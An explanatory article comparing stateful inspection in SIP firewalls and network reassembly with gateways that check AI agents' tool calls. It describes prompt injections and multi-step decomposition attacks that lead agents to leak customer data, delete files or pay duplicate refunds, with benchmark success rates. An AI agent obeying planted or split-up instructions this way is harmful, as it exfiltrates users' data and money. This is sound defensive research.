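# Stateful session inspection, from SIP firewalls to AI agents: can it block multi-step attacks that per-call filters miss?

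## Tool-using agents, per-call filters and harm split over several calls

Stateful session inspection is a security technique that allows or blocks each message based on its content and what has already happened in the session. Firewalls have long worked this way, including those for SIP, the protocol that sets up internet phone calls. Researchers now apply the technique to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, such as a mailbox or a payment system. An attacker can get an agent to cause harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary, and a filter that checks each step in isolation will let them all through. How much a stateful check can stop depends on what it stores and how the attacker has spread the harm across the steps.

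### The agent loop and the gateway

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as a language model run in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The software around the model runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or runs out of room for more text. The trace is the ordered record of the calls, their arguments and results. A session is the series of calls that an inspector treats as one unit and tracks in one record.

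An agent acts on the outside world through tool calls, so the natural place to check them is the point where they leave the agent. A gateway sits at that point and can allow or block a call before it runs. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) gives another reason to put the check there: text that the model reads can manipulate it, so a security design should treat the model as untrusted. A gateway also requires no change to the model, but it has no effect on a program that reaches the database or mail server by another route.

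Most gateways in use today are per-call filters, also called stateless. If tᵢ is the name of the tool in the i-th call and pᵢ its arguments, a per-call filter computes its verdict from those two things alone:

verdictᵢ = f(tᵢ, pᵢ)

Typical rules of this type, according to Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, refuse any transfer above a set amount or restrict the agent to an approved list of tools. Stateful inspection adds a stored record s, which the gateway consults before each call and updates after it, using the result rᵢ:

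verdictᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, tᵢ, pᵢ), and then sᵢ = g(sᵢ₋₁, tᵢ, pᵢ, rᵢ)

A session inspector's record of earlier calls can be as small as one yes-or-no flag or as large as the whole trace. Some rule-based products already keep a flag from earlier in the session, so in practice the difference between per-call filters and session inspection is partly one of degree. Kekatos and colleagues argue that these products still lack a common language for rules that span several steps, and that developers therefore write such rules from scratch for each application.

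### The planted ticket

An example adapted from Dang shows what a per-call filter misses. A customer-service agent has three tools, read_ticket, write_summary and send_email. Normally, it reads a customer's ticket, writes a summary for the file and emails a reply. An attacker plants instructions in a ticket telling the agent to send the customer's details to an address the attacker controls. The agent calls read_ticket, skips the summary and calls send_email.

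Each call is valid on its own. Reading tickets is the agent's job, and the email has a well-formed address and uses a permitted tool. A stricter per-call rule would not help much, because the gateway cannot refuse outside addresses when customers have them, and a filter that searches outgoing mail for personal details would also stop many legitimate replies. The theft differs from a normal reply because the agent never wrote the summary and the recipient's address came from the ticket's text. Both differences lie in the earlier part of the session. An attacker can remove the first by letting the agent write the summary before sending the email, which restores the usual order of calls, but still has to supply the address.

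Aegis is a firewall that scans each tool call for known signs of attack. Dang tested it with attacks made up of individually valid calls, and up to 75% of them got through. Aegis keeps statistics on how often events occur, but it stores nothing about the sequence of calls in a session.

### Two adversaries

The outsider in the ticket example uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an agent reads to make the agent act against its user's wishes. In other attacks, the user is the attacker and asks the agent for one thing after another. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these two settings "environment-as-adversary" and "user-as-adversary".

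The distinction matters because many defences depend on the user being trustworthy. For example, the agent design CaMeL separates the user's instructions from the untrusted data that tools return, so that text planted in the data cannot change the plan. Li, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAC* that this separation does not protect against an attacker who gives the instructions. Requiring confirmation before sensitive actions could still help, if someone other than the attacker confirms them.

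Agents also differ in whether they better resist malicious users or planted instructions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, attacked several agent systems in simulated copies of services such as Gmail and PayPal. Claude Code and agents built with OpenAI's software did worse against malicious users, while the reverse was true of agents built on Google's Gemini. The highest attack success rate with planted instructions was 55.7%, against Google's agent kit. With malicious users it was 59.6%, against an open-source agent called OpenClaw running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

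Prompt injection can be staged over several steps. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blocking at the Boundary*, searched for injections that take effect through at least two causally connected steps while the agent continues its assigned work. They confirmed 240 such attacks on Claude Code and 239 on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, across eight kinds of workflow. This shows that staged injection is feasible on commercial agents. The counts do not measure how often an attempt succeeds, because the researchers kept searching and retained only the attacks that worked.

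When the user is the attacker, the usual method is decomposition, in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless. Pramod and colleagues define it formally. Let h be the harmful goal and q₁, …, q_k the sub-requests. The sequence is a decomposition attack if

⋃ᵢ qᵢ ⊨ h, and for every i, qᵢ ⊭ h

where ⊨ stands for "is enough to accomplish". Together the sub-requests achieve the goal, and none of them does so alone. In the harmful examples that they took over for their benchmark, k runs from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. It follows from the definition that a filter which blocks only requests sufficient for the goal will pass every part of the attack. The definition does not require the parts to look innocent, however, and a clumsy decomposition may contain a request that a per-call filter would stop for its own sake. Nor does it say that all k parts are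 necessary. Three requests out of seven may already be enough, in which case an inspector that waits for the full set will act too late.

### Four ways to spread the harm

Stateful inspection is useful only if the stored record contains the fact that makes the sequence of calls harmful. That fact depends on how the attacker split the harm across the calls, and there are at least four ways to do this.

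Sometimes the order is what is wrong. A step that should come first is missing, as when the customer-service agent sends an email without the usual summary. Kekatos and colleagues write rules about order in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must come before what. Their rule for irreversible actions is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

which means that at every moment and for every action a, if a is destructive, then an approval of a has occurred at some earlier point. A gateway that enforces it has to remember approvals, and needs no understanding of what the agent is trying to do.

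A call can also be harmful because of data it takes from an earlier call. The address in the planted ticket is dangerous because of its source, and the same address would be harmless if it came from the customer's file. Chen and colleagues describe a more elaborate case, in which planted messages add two items to a user's to-do list, one to change the user's emergency contact and one to transfer a deposit to the emergency contact. The payment goes to a person listed in the user's own records, and only the earlier edit shows that this person is the attacker. A gateway can catch the transfer if it has recorded where the contact's details came from. A list of tool names alone would not include that information.

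A harmless call can become harmful when an agent repeats it, even if each call is identical. For example, adjusting a heating system once is routine, but several adjustments within a few hours may damage it, so the rule has to count calls and note their times. Liu and colleagues confirmed an attack on an agent that handled refunds for an online shop. In a run without the attack, the agent paid two refunds and noted that another order had already been refunded. In the attacked run, a planted notice claimed that this earlier refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, the amount and the payee against genuine records, found that they matched, and paid $3,612.59 again. To catch the duplicate, the gateway would have needed the shop's records as well as a count of the session's calls, because the earlier payment was evidently made before the session began.

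The last way is to divide the task into different jobs whose combined effect is harmful. Li and colleagues give an example with a patent application. The user asks the agent to compress the document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and then to free disk space by deleting all ZIP files. No approval is missing and no suspicious address appears. A gateway could still stop the third step if it tracked how many copies of the document remained, but someone would have to think of that rule beforehand, and a different divided task would need a different rule. Division is therefore the hardest of the four to capture in fixed rules. The methods can also be combined, as in the duplicate refund, which depended on both repetition and false data from a tool result.

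### Evidence that chains of ordinary calls work

The most direct test of attacks split over several calls is STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining), which Li and colleagues first released in September 2025. They built 483 chains of two to six tool calls in simulated settings such as banking, travel booking and office work. Every call in a chain is benign except the last, which completes the harm. The agent received a conversation in which the earlier calls had already been made, and the attacker, who was always the user, then had up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call.

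Li and colleagues mainly measure the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that fully achieve the attacker's goal. They used GPT-4.1 as a judge model to score how far each attempt got.

| Model behind the agent | Success after one turn | Success after three turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 86.3% | 92.3% |
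| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.9% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-Large | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-Small | 80.7% | 91.3% |
| Magistral-Small | 46.2% | 77.8% |
| Average | 80.0% | 91.2% |

Magistral-Small's figure is lower partly because the model sometimes failed to complete the requests, though it seldom refused them. Across all eight models, the agents recognised and refused the attack at the third turn in only 1.2% of cases.

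These rates need some discounting. The earlier turns were written into the conversation in advance, so the test measured whether an agent takes the last step after it appears to have cooperated with the earlier ones, not whether an attacker could lead it through the whole chain. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could forge such a history, for instance by taking over an account, but not every attacker has that access. The benchmark also includes only chains that ran successfully in the simulated setting.

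In 390 of the cases, the attacker also asked for the same final goal in a single request, without the preceding steps. This worked 72.8% of the time, against 95.1% for the full chain. The chain added about 22 percentage points, but most of the harm could be done without it. On real file and browser tools, where the attacker no longer knew in advance what data the agent held, prepared chains succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 35.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for an attacker who improvised.

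One defence in the same study instructed GPT-4.1 to review the entire conversation and weigh harms against benefits before each call. With this instruction, attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time after one turn, down from 87.4%, but the rate was back up to 86.7% by the third turn. An agent already has the whole history in its context, and instructing it to consider that history did not provide lasting protection against an attacker who could rephrase.

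Later tests suggest that newer models still have this weakness. Wang and colleagues, who developed a defence called ShadowMem, ran STAC against an undefended agent on GPT-5.1, and every attack in their small test set succeeded. Their separate breakdown by length, which evidently includes other cases, shows success rates of 89.7% for attacks of up to two turns and 100% for those of five or more. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on MT-AgentRisk, a different benchmark of decomposed tasks, and found an average attack success rate of 84%. They report that checks on single actions fail on this benchmark because each step is permissible.

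The nearest evidence for mid-2026 models comes from a related attack. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer tried to talk a retail agent into breaking a written company policy. The agents failed in 28% of cases with Claude Opus 4.8, 34% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures include cases where the agent resisted the attack but then did not carry out the permitted alternative, so the figures are not pure attack success rates. They also don't show progress since STAC, because persuasion and chaining are different attacks.

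In that study, failures rose to 42%, 51% and 51% respectively when the customer first completed an unrelated, honest task in the same conversation. But spreading the same request over more and shorter messages did not by itself raise the failure rate of Mistral-Large-3, one of the two models for which the study shows the effect in detail.

### What a block costs

A gateway can achieve a low attack success rate by blocking everything. An early, untrained version of ShadowMem reduced STAC's success rate to zero but also prevented the agent from completing any honest task. Any result for a gateway therefore also needs a false-positive rate, the share of harmless calls or sessions that an inspector flags or blocks.

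Kekatos and colleagues show a trade-off between catching attacks and leaving harmless sessions alone. They checked recorded traces after the fact against five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one class of risky action, such as deleting something or sending money. The rules flagged the harmful final call in 71.8% of the 483 STAC chains. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless sessions from AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark, run with a GPT-4o agent. In the AgentDojo banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless sessions.

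The rules depend on earlier events, but the AgentDojo traces contain almost none that the rules could use. The traces record no approvals, so every payment and outgoing email counted as unapproved, and a per-call filter with a list of forbidden verbs would have blocked the same calls. A per-call filter can therefore stop many multi-step attacks, but it will also block a good deal of ordinary work. The case for stateful inspection is that, with a better record of earlier events, the gateway might block the same attacks while allowing more legitimate sessions.

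False-positive rates are comparable only when they count the same thing. Pramod and colleagues count sessions, and require that a monitor, meaning a separate model that reads the trace and scores how suspicious it is, flag fewer than 10% of the harmless ones. Liu and colleagues count single actions. If an inspector wrongly blocks each harmless call with probability p, and its errors are independent, then the chance that it interrupts a harmless session of n calls is

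1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 6% and ten calls in the session, that comes to 46%. The true figure will usually be lower, because errors in a real session are seldom independent. An inspector that misreads a task once will probably misread it again.

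## How a SIP firewall keeps track of a call

By the early 2000s, internet telephony engineers were dealing with attacks made of valid messages. An internet call ends when one phone sends the other a request to hang up, and a stranger can write that request just as easily. Lahmadi and Festor (2009) point out in *SecSip* that an attacker can end someone else's call this way without breaking any rule of a firewall that checks only addresses and ports. Their firewall, also called SecSip, compares each message with a record of the call so far.

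### One phone call in three scopes

SIP, the Session Initiation Protocol, sets up, changes and ends calls. The audio travels separately, usually over RTP, the Real-time Transport Protocol. *SIP* (Rosenberg, 2002), the text of the standard, gives the example of a call from Alice to Bob. Alice's phone sends an INVITE. Bob's phone reports that it is ringing, and replies 200 OK when Bob picks up. Alice's phone confirms with an ACK, and the two begin to talk. Bob hangs up first, so his phone sends a BYE and Alice's phone acknowledges it.

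| Message | Sent by | From field | To field |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVITE | Alice | Alice, tag 1928301774 | Bob, no tag yet |
| 180 Ringing | Bob | Alice, tag 1928301774 | Bob, tag a6c85cf |
| 200 OK | Bob | Alice, tag 1928301774 | Bob, tag a6c85cf |
| ACK | Alice | Alice, tag 1928301774 | Bob, tag a6c85cf |
| BYE | Bob | Bob, tag a6c85cf | Alice, tag 1928301774 |
| 200 OK | Alice | Bob, tag a6c85cf | Alice, tag 1928301774 |

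A tag is a random string that each phone adds to its own name for the length of the call. The From field names whoever made the request, and a reply copies it unchanged. Bob's 200 OK therefore still has Alice in the From field.

A firewall can read this exchange at three scopes, from smallest to largest: the message, the transaction and the dialog. A transaction is one request and all the replies to it. A phone matches a reply to its request by the request's name and an identifier called the branch. A dialog is the relationship between the two phones for the whole call. The Call-ID and the two tags identify it.

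Several of the standard's rules depend on the state of the dialog. No phone may send a BYE outside a dialog. The phone that received the call may not send one while it is still ringing, and after answering it must wait for the ACK or a timeout. A per-message filter cannot enforce these rules, because a BYE does not show whether an ACK came before it.

### A temporary port for the audio

Even a basic SIP firewall has to remember something about each call to let the audio through. Juniper Networks, a network equipment maker, explains why in its documentation. SIP messages arrive at a fixed port, 5060, so an administrator can allow them with a fixed rule. But the phones choose new audio ports for each call and may change them partway through, so no fixed rule can cover them.

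The firewall instead reads the port numbers from the SIP messages. An INVITE and its 200 OK normally contain a session description, a few lines of text that give the address and port where each phone will receive audio. Fortinet's *How the SIP ALG creates RTP pinholes* gives an example. Phone A's INVITE lists port 4000 for audio, and the firewall opens that port and port 4001, which carries reports on the quality of the stream. Phone B's reply lists port 8000, and the firewall opens 8000 and 8001. Engineers call these openings pinholes. When the call ends, the firewall deletes its record of the call and closes the pinholes.

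Whether a packet for port 4000 gets through thus depends on an earlier message. However, Fortinet's pinhole accepts packets from any source address and port, because the session description specifies only where a phone will listen. Anyone who learns that listening address and port can send packets through it. ATO Pathways' *The Session Border Controller (SBC) (or similar firewall type device) must perform* reproduces a requirement for a US military network that describes checking whether a packet belongs to a known session as "relatively weak but somewhat effective", and authenticating the packet's source as preferable.

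Closing the pinhole is harder than opening it, because the BYE may never arrive. Fortinet's *Stateful SIP tracking, call termination, and session inactivity timeout* lists several causes, including a crashed phone, a network failure and an attacker who withholds the message. The firewall therefore uses one timer to end an idle dialog unless a new INVITE or an update arrives in time, and another to limit how long any call may last.

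The firewall can do all this only if it can read the session description. The SIP standard lets phones encrypt the message body, which contains the description, while the headers stay readable so that servers along the way can route the message. When Juniper's firewall receives an encrypted description, it passes the message and logs the event but cannot open a port, so the phones can agree on a call and then hear nothing. Encrypting the whole connection between two servers also hides the Call-ID and tags from any firewall in between.

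### SecSip's record of a session

SecSip sits between the internet and the phones and servers it protects. It captures each SIP message and parses it into a tree of named fields, skipping any field that no loaded rule refers to. It then finds the session's record, updates its values, runs the rules for this kind of transaction, and either forwards the message or drops it. SecSip applies its rules to each packet without buffering, even when the SIP message is incomplete, which matters if an attacker splits a message across several packets.

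Lahmadi and Festor give two definitions of the key SecSip uses to identify a session. Their description of the architecture uses the Call-ID and the two tags, as the standard does, but their description of the rule language uses the Call-ID and the IP addresses of the two ends. These keys can group messages differently. In the standard's example, the INVITE reaches Bob through two intermediate servers, while the BYE goes directly from his phone to Alice's. If the key used the addresses on the packets, a firewall beside Bob's phone would assign the two messages to different calls.

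The first INVITE has only one of the tags, so the firewall has to complete the key when the first reply arrives. Bob's BYE has both tags in reversed positions, so the firewall also has to treat both orders as the same call.

By default, a stored value lasts only as long as the message it came from. A rule can make SecSip keep the value for the whole transaction or dialog, in one of three containers. A set keeps each value once, in no order, a list keeps values in order, and a bag is a set that allows repeats. Rules can also declare counters, which rise with each matching message and fall at a fixed rate.

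The rules follow a formal scheme. Lahmadi and Festor write a vulnerability as a pair

v = (f, P)

where P is the set of stored states in which the weakness exists and f is the change of state that an attack would bring about. A rule adds the resulting state, S′ = f(P), and a set of actions A. When SecSip detects that a message would lead to S′, it carries out A before the message can take effect on the real network. SecSip is therefore a gateway, like those for agents.

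The order of the rules matters because some write to the record and others read from it. SecSip sorts them at startup, so a rule that counts INVITEs runs before one that drops messages once the count passes a limit, whichever the administrator wrote first.

### The forged BYE

The first attack that Lahmadi and Festor work through is the forged request to hang up. Their rules keep a set F of all the From values that have appeared in the session. In simplified notation:

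if the request is not a BYE: F ← F ∪ {From}

if the request is a BYE and From ∉ F: drop it

The rule stops a forged message only if its From value is new to the session. Suppose Alice and Bob are talking and an attacker sends Bob's phone a BYE. If the attacker puts a new name in the From field, SecSip drops the message because the name is not in F. If the attacker copies Alice's From value, which has been in F since the INVITE, the message passes and the call ends.

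Copying the value adds no work for a capable attacker. Rosenberg describes one who captures the first messages of a call, learns the tags and inserts a BYE that seems to come from either speaker. The attacker needs those tags anyway, because a phone that follows the standard looks for a matching dialog and returns an error if it finds none. Alice's tag is part of her From value, so an attacker who can deceive Bob's phone in her name can already pass the firewall. The rule is more useful for phones that skip the dialog check. An earlier version of SIP allowed a BYE without tags, and SecSip was meant to protect devices with known faults.

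Taken literally, the rule would also block a legitimate message. In the table above, every From value before the BYE is Alice's, because Bob's phone has only sent replies. Bob's BYE is the first message with his name in that field, so SecSip would drop it. Storing the To values as well would fix this error but would also let through messages forged in Bob's name.

Lahmadi and Festor declare a second store, which holds the source IP address for each From value, but the rule that drops the BYE does not check it. Comparing the addresses would catch a forger who copies the From value and sends from another machine, but not one who also falsifies the source address. Rosenberg treats such falsification as an ordinary part of attacks on SIP.

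Other requests within a call have the same weakness. *Intrusion detection mechanisms for VoIP applications* (Nassar, State and Festor, 2006) describes how an attacker who has seen the original INVITE can take over a call. The attacker copies the Call-ID and tags into a new INVITE and raises the sequence number by one, so every field is consistent with the session. The attacker then sends it to either phone and, if that phone does not authenticate the sender, can redirect the audio.

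A message that fits the session can therefore still come from an attacker, and keeping a longer record does not help if the attacker can read the same messages as the firewall. Rosenberg's remedy is to authenticate the sender of the BYE. The receiving phone only has to verify that the BYE comes from the party with whom it set up the dialog, and does not need to know that party's real-world identity.

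### The flood of INVITEs

In the second example, an attacker sends so many INVITEs that a phone or server runs out of capacity. Only the number of requests makes them harmful, as with an agent's repeated tool calls. Lahmadi and Festor describe a rule that allows 15 attempts in one minute, after which SecSip drops further transactions.

The counter they declare works somewhat differently from that description. It goes up by one with each INVITE and down by ten every 60 seconds. If INVITEs arrive at a steady rate of r a minute, with r above ten, the counter reaches

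c_k = kr − 10(k − 1)

by the end of minute k. At 12 a minute it peaks at 12, then 14, then 16, so SecSip starts to drop calls in the third minute, although the rate never exceeded 15. The counter tolerates a short burst better than steady traffic. A busy switchboard could run into the limit without any attack.

It is also unclear which INVITEs the counter adds together. An attacker who floods a phone normally starts a new call each time, with a new Call-ID and a new branch. If SecSip kept a separate counter for each dialog or transaction, as the wording of the rule suggests, each counter would reach only one. To stop the flood, the firewall has to count INVITEs across calls.

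*VoIP Intrusion Detection Through Interacting Protocol State Machines* (Sengar, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2006) detects INVITE floods by counting the INVITEs sent to the same destination within a time window. The limit depends on how many calls that type of phone can handle. Because the count is per destination, it also covers a flood from many machines at once. However, it cannot distinguish an attacker's INVITEs from an honest caller's, so a firewall that drops every INVITE above the limit also stops honest callers from reaching the phone, as the attacker intended.

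A slow attacker can stay below any rate limit. Nassar and colleagues describe an attacker who dials nine numbers, five seconds apart, to find out which ones exist in an organisation. SecSip's counter would reach nine. Their proposed detector combines several measurements by Bayesian inference. The request rate also looks normal there, but the number of different destinations does not. They worked through the example by hand with probabilities they chose themselves, so it illustrates the method but does not measure its accuracy.

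### What the record costs

To test SecSip's speed, Lahmadi and Festor placed it between a machine that generated INVITEs and a target, and raised the rate from 10 to 1,000 messages a second. The delay stayed below one millisecond up to nearly 500 messages a second. They loaded no rules for this test, so it measures the overhead of capturing, parsing and forwarding messages. In a second test they held the rate at 60 messages a second and raised the number of rules from 1 to 650. SecSip kept up with the traffic, but the delay grew with the number of rules. They concluded that rule processing was the largest part of the overhead.

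Lahmadi and Festor did not measure what share of attacks SecSip blocked or how many legitimate calls it interrupted, so neither test shows how well it protects a phone. Testing even one ordinary call in which the recipient hangs up first would have shown whether the BYE rule behaves as its printed form implies.

Tracking calls also takes memory, which attackers can exploit. In a state-holding attack, the attacker starts many sessions and abandons them, filling the firewall's memory with records of calls that will never end. Nassar and colleagues warn of a similar attack in which many requests to open audio ports overwhelm the firewall until it no longer protects anything. Per-message filters are immune to these attacks because they store nothing.

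To limit the damage, SecSip lets a rule cap the size of a stored value, for instance at 1,024 bytes for an address. Each container also has a timer that depends on its scope. When the timer runs out, SecSip deletes the object and blocks further traffic on it.

The length of the timer matters more than the size of a record. If new calls arrive at a rate λ and the firewall keeps each record for a time T, it holds about λT records at once. Sengar and colleagues needed about 490 bytes per call, 450 for the SIP state and 40 for the audio. At 500 abandoned calls a second, a one-hour timer would leave 1.8 million records in memory, or nearly 900 megabytes, while a three-minute timer would leave about 44 megabytes. But many genuine calls last longer than three minutes, and the firewall will block their later messages if it has deleted their records. It can use signs of activity, such as continuing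 audio or a periodic new INVITE, to keep the records of long calls while deleting those of abandoned ones.

### Checking the call against its audio

The forged BYE defeats SecSip's rule because the rule relies only on fields that the attacker can copy. *SCIDIVE* (Wu, Bagchi and colleagues, 2003), an earlier detector, follows a call's audio packets as well as its SIP messages, which gives it evidence that the attacker does not control. When an attacker sends Alice's phone a BYE in Bob's name, Alice's phone stops sending audio, but Bob's phone keeps sending because it has no sign that anything has happened. The standard requires a phone to stop sending audio as soon as it issues a BYE, so audio that still arrives from Bob is evidence that his phone did not send the BYE.

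SCIDIVE sorts the packets of each call into separate trails, one for SIP and one for audio, and its rules look for events that span both. The forged BYE triggers an alarm at the next audio packet from Bob. Wu and colleagues express the delay as

D = 20 + N_audio − (G + N_SIP)

in milliseconds. Phones typically send an audio packet every 20 milliseconds, G is the moment within that interval when the attacker sends the BYE, and the two N terms are the network delays of the audio packet and the BYE. If the attacker's timing is random and the network delays are equal on average, the expected value of D is 10 milliseconds.

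SCIDIVE monitors the audio for only a limited time after the BYE, so it misses the forgery if the network loses Bob's next packets or delays them beyond that time. It also raises a false alarm when a genuine BYE overtakes Bob's last audio packet. In their simplified calculation, Wu and colleagues assume that the BYE and the last audio packet leave at the same instant, and that their delays are independent and follow the same distribution. By symmetry, the BYE would then arrive first about half the time, although Wu and colleagues call this rare. A real phone may leave a gap of some milliseconds between the two, which would lower the figure, but Wu and colleagues did not measure it.

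Sengar and colleagues dealt with this by waiting briefly after a BYE before treating audio as an attack. They modelled SIP and the audio as two linked state machines. A state machine is a set of states with rules for moving between them, and theirs can also store variables, such as the call's addresses and ports. When a BYE arrives, the SIP machine moves from "call established" to a state in which teardown has begun, and signals the audio machine to start a timer. They suggest a timer of about one network round trip, so that packets already on the way can arrive. Any audio after the timer runs out counts as an attack. This method raises the alarm later than SCIDIVE does, but gives fewer false alarms.

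Even a correct alarm does not establish what happened. Sengar and colleagues mention a fraud in which a caller sends a genuine BYE to stop the billing and then keeps talking. A forged BYE would leave the same record, so it would not show whether the speaker is the victim or the culprit.

The main drawback for blocking is that both systems raise an alarm only after the BYE has reached the phone and the call is over. A firewall could hold each BYE briefly and discard it if the audio continued, but this would slightly delay every hang-up, and neither group tried it.

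The audio needs its own check because a pinhole accepts packets from any source. When Wu and colleagues sent random bytes to a phone in the middle of a call, one phone program crashed and another played broken speech. SCIDIVE detects such packets by raising an alarm when the sequence numbers of two consecutive packets differ by more than 100. This works against random bytes, but an attacker who can read the stream could number false packets just ahead of the real ones and stay within the limit.

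A session record can also prevent false alarms. A phone registering with its server often sends its first request without a password, receives an error and tries again with the right response. Wu and colleagues note that a detector that only counts these errors would flag many ordinary phones. A detector that links each error to its request and session can recognise the normal pattern. It can also distinguish a flood, in which a client repeats the same request endlessly, from password guessing, in which the client sends a different response each time.

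The best detection result comes from Sengar and colleagues. In a simulated network with two hours of calls, their system detected all of the few known attacks tested, without a false alarm. It added about 100 milliseconds to call setup time and 1.5 milliseconds to the audio delay. However, they had written a signature for each attack beforehand, and they left detecting unknown attacks to later work.

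### What the published protocol contributes

These systems could be built quickly because the SIP standard already lists the types of request and specifies which may follow which. Sengar and colleagues could derive their state machines from it without first recording traffic to learn what normal calls look like. Every message identifies its call, and a BYE message marks the call's end. A phone must stop its audio when it sends a BYE, so audio that continues afterward is suspicious.

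Even with a standard, legitimate calls do not always follow the simple order. Alice may send a CANCEL just as Bob picks up, so that the cancellation and the answer cross in the network. Both phones have followed the rules, and Alice's phone may then either continue the call or end it with a BYE, so a firewall would be wrong to treat an answer after a CANCEL as an attack. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, has issued a separate document on such race conditions, with a state machine for dialogs that begin with an INVITE. SIP also allows extensions, and the standard forbids servers that relay messages from refusing a request just because they do not recognize its type. A firewall that accepted only the original types would eventually block legitimate calls.

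AI agents usually have no such standard for the order of their tool calls. A tool's description specifies its arguments, but no published document requires the customer-service agent with the planted ticket to call write_summary before send_email. A gateway has to get that order another way, for example by learning it from past runs.

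## How attacks split over packets get past inspection, and what reassembly fixes

A firewall can keep a good record of a session and still miss an attack whose text is split across packets. SecSip, for example, keeps information from earlier messages but applies its rules to each packet as it arrives, so a rule that searches for a certain word may miss it when the word is split between two packets. Finding the word requires reassembly, which means joining the pieces before inspecting them.

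### One signature, two packets

Suppose a machine executes the command OPENSAFE, and an inspector in front of it blocks any packet containing that word. The word is the inspector's signature, the pattern it uses to detect the attack. An attacker sends the text "RUN OPENSAFE" in two packets.

| Packet | Position in the stream | Text | Contains OPENSAFE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Characters 1 to 8 | RUN OPEN | No |
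| Second | Characters 9 to 12 | SAFE | No |
| Both joined | Characters 1 to 12 | RUN OPENSAFE | Yes |

A per-packet filter checks whether the signature σ appears in any single one of the packet texts d₁, …, dₙ. An inspector that reassembles searches for σ in d₁d₂…dₙ, the texts joined in order. As long as the packets arrive in order, the inspector only has to keep the last seven characters of the preceding text in memory, because OPENSAFE has eight letters and a match that ends in the new packet can begin at most seven characters before it.

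*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) describes two levels at which networks split data. TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and many other exchanges, cuts data into segments and gives each a sequence number. Below it, the Internet Protocol (IP) can break a packet into fragments when it is too large for a link on its route. Each fragment carries an offset, its position in the original packet. Packets often arrive out of order, so the receiving machine, or host, uses the sequence numbers and offsets to restore the order, and an inspector has to do the same. Some inspectors at the time joined TCP segments in the order they arrived, which garbled even ordinary traffic.

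The inspector also has to store early pieces until the missing ones arrive. This exposes it to the same state-holding attack as a SIP firewall, because an attacker can send packets that are never completed. If the inspector deletes incomplete packets after a time limit, that limit has to match the host's. Otherwise the attacker can wait until the inspector has deleted the first pieces and then send the last one, which the host can still join to the rest. The same trick works on whole connections that the inspector drops when they are idle. Ptacek and Newsham call it the "Sneakers" attack.

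### When inspector and host rebuild different streams

Reassembly would be enough if the inspector always rebuilt the same text as the host, but Ptacek and Newsham showed that an attacker can make the two versions differ. They studied intrusion detection systems, which watch a copy of the traffic and raise an alarm when they detect an attack. Such a system has to predict how the host will handle each packet, and it can be wrong in two ways.

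In an insertion attack, the inspector accepts a packet that the host discards. Suppose the attacker sends OPEN, then an X with a wrong checksum (a number used to detect damage in transit) for the next position, and finally SAFE, starting at the same position as the X. The host discards the X and reads OPENSAFE. An inspector that does not verify checksums and keeps the first character it receives for each position reads OPENXAFE and finds no match.

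In an evasion attack, the host accepts a packet that the inspector discards. If that packet contains SAFE, the inspector reads only OPEN. Making an inspector stricter protects it against insertion but makes evasion easier, so it is safe only if it handles packets exactly as the host does.

The inspector and the host can also read a stream differently when neither discards a packet. For example, an attacker can send OPENCAFE and then an S for the position of the C, while the host is still waiting for an earlier piece of the stream. A host that keeps the older character reads OPENCAFE, and a host that prefers the newer one reads OPENSAFE. In 1998, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux preferred the newer data in some overlaps. Solaris 2.6 kept the older data when IP fragments overlapped, but preferred the newer data in some overlaps of TCP segments. An inspector therefore needed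 to know which operating system each host ran and which rule that system applied to each protocol.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four widely used products by sending a string from a known attack on web servers to a FreeBSD host. The table shows five of their 27 tests. In the fourth one shown, the host discarded the string, so a correct inspector would not have raised an alert.

| How the string arrived | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
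|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one packet | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| In ordered one-character TCP segments | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| In ordered IP fragments | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| In segments with a wrong TCP checksum | False alarm | False alarm | Silent | False alarm |
| In the packet that opens the connection | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |

All four products could join TCP segments that arrived in order, so the two-packet OPENSAFE attack would have failed against them. None found the string in IP fragments, even when the fragments arrived in order and did not overlap. NFR reassembled a fragmented packet in a separate test, but it could not search a TCP stream that arrived in fragments.

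The last two rows show how hard it was to decide how strict to be. SessionWall-3 correctly discarded segments with bad checksums but ignored data that the host accepted in the opening packet. RealSecure and NFR handled the opening packet correctly but accepted segments with bad checksums. NetRanger got both wrong. These were early versions, and Ptacek and Newsham warn against ranking the products by how many tests they failed, because a single bug could cause several failures.

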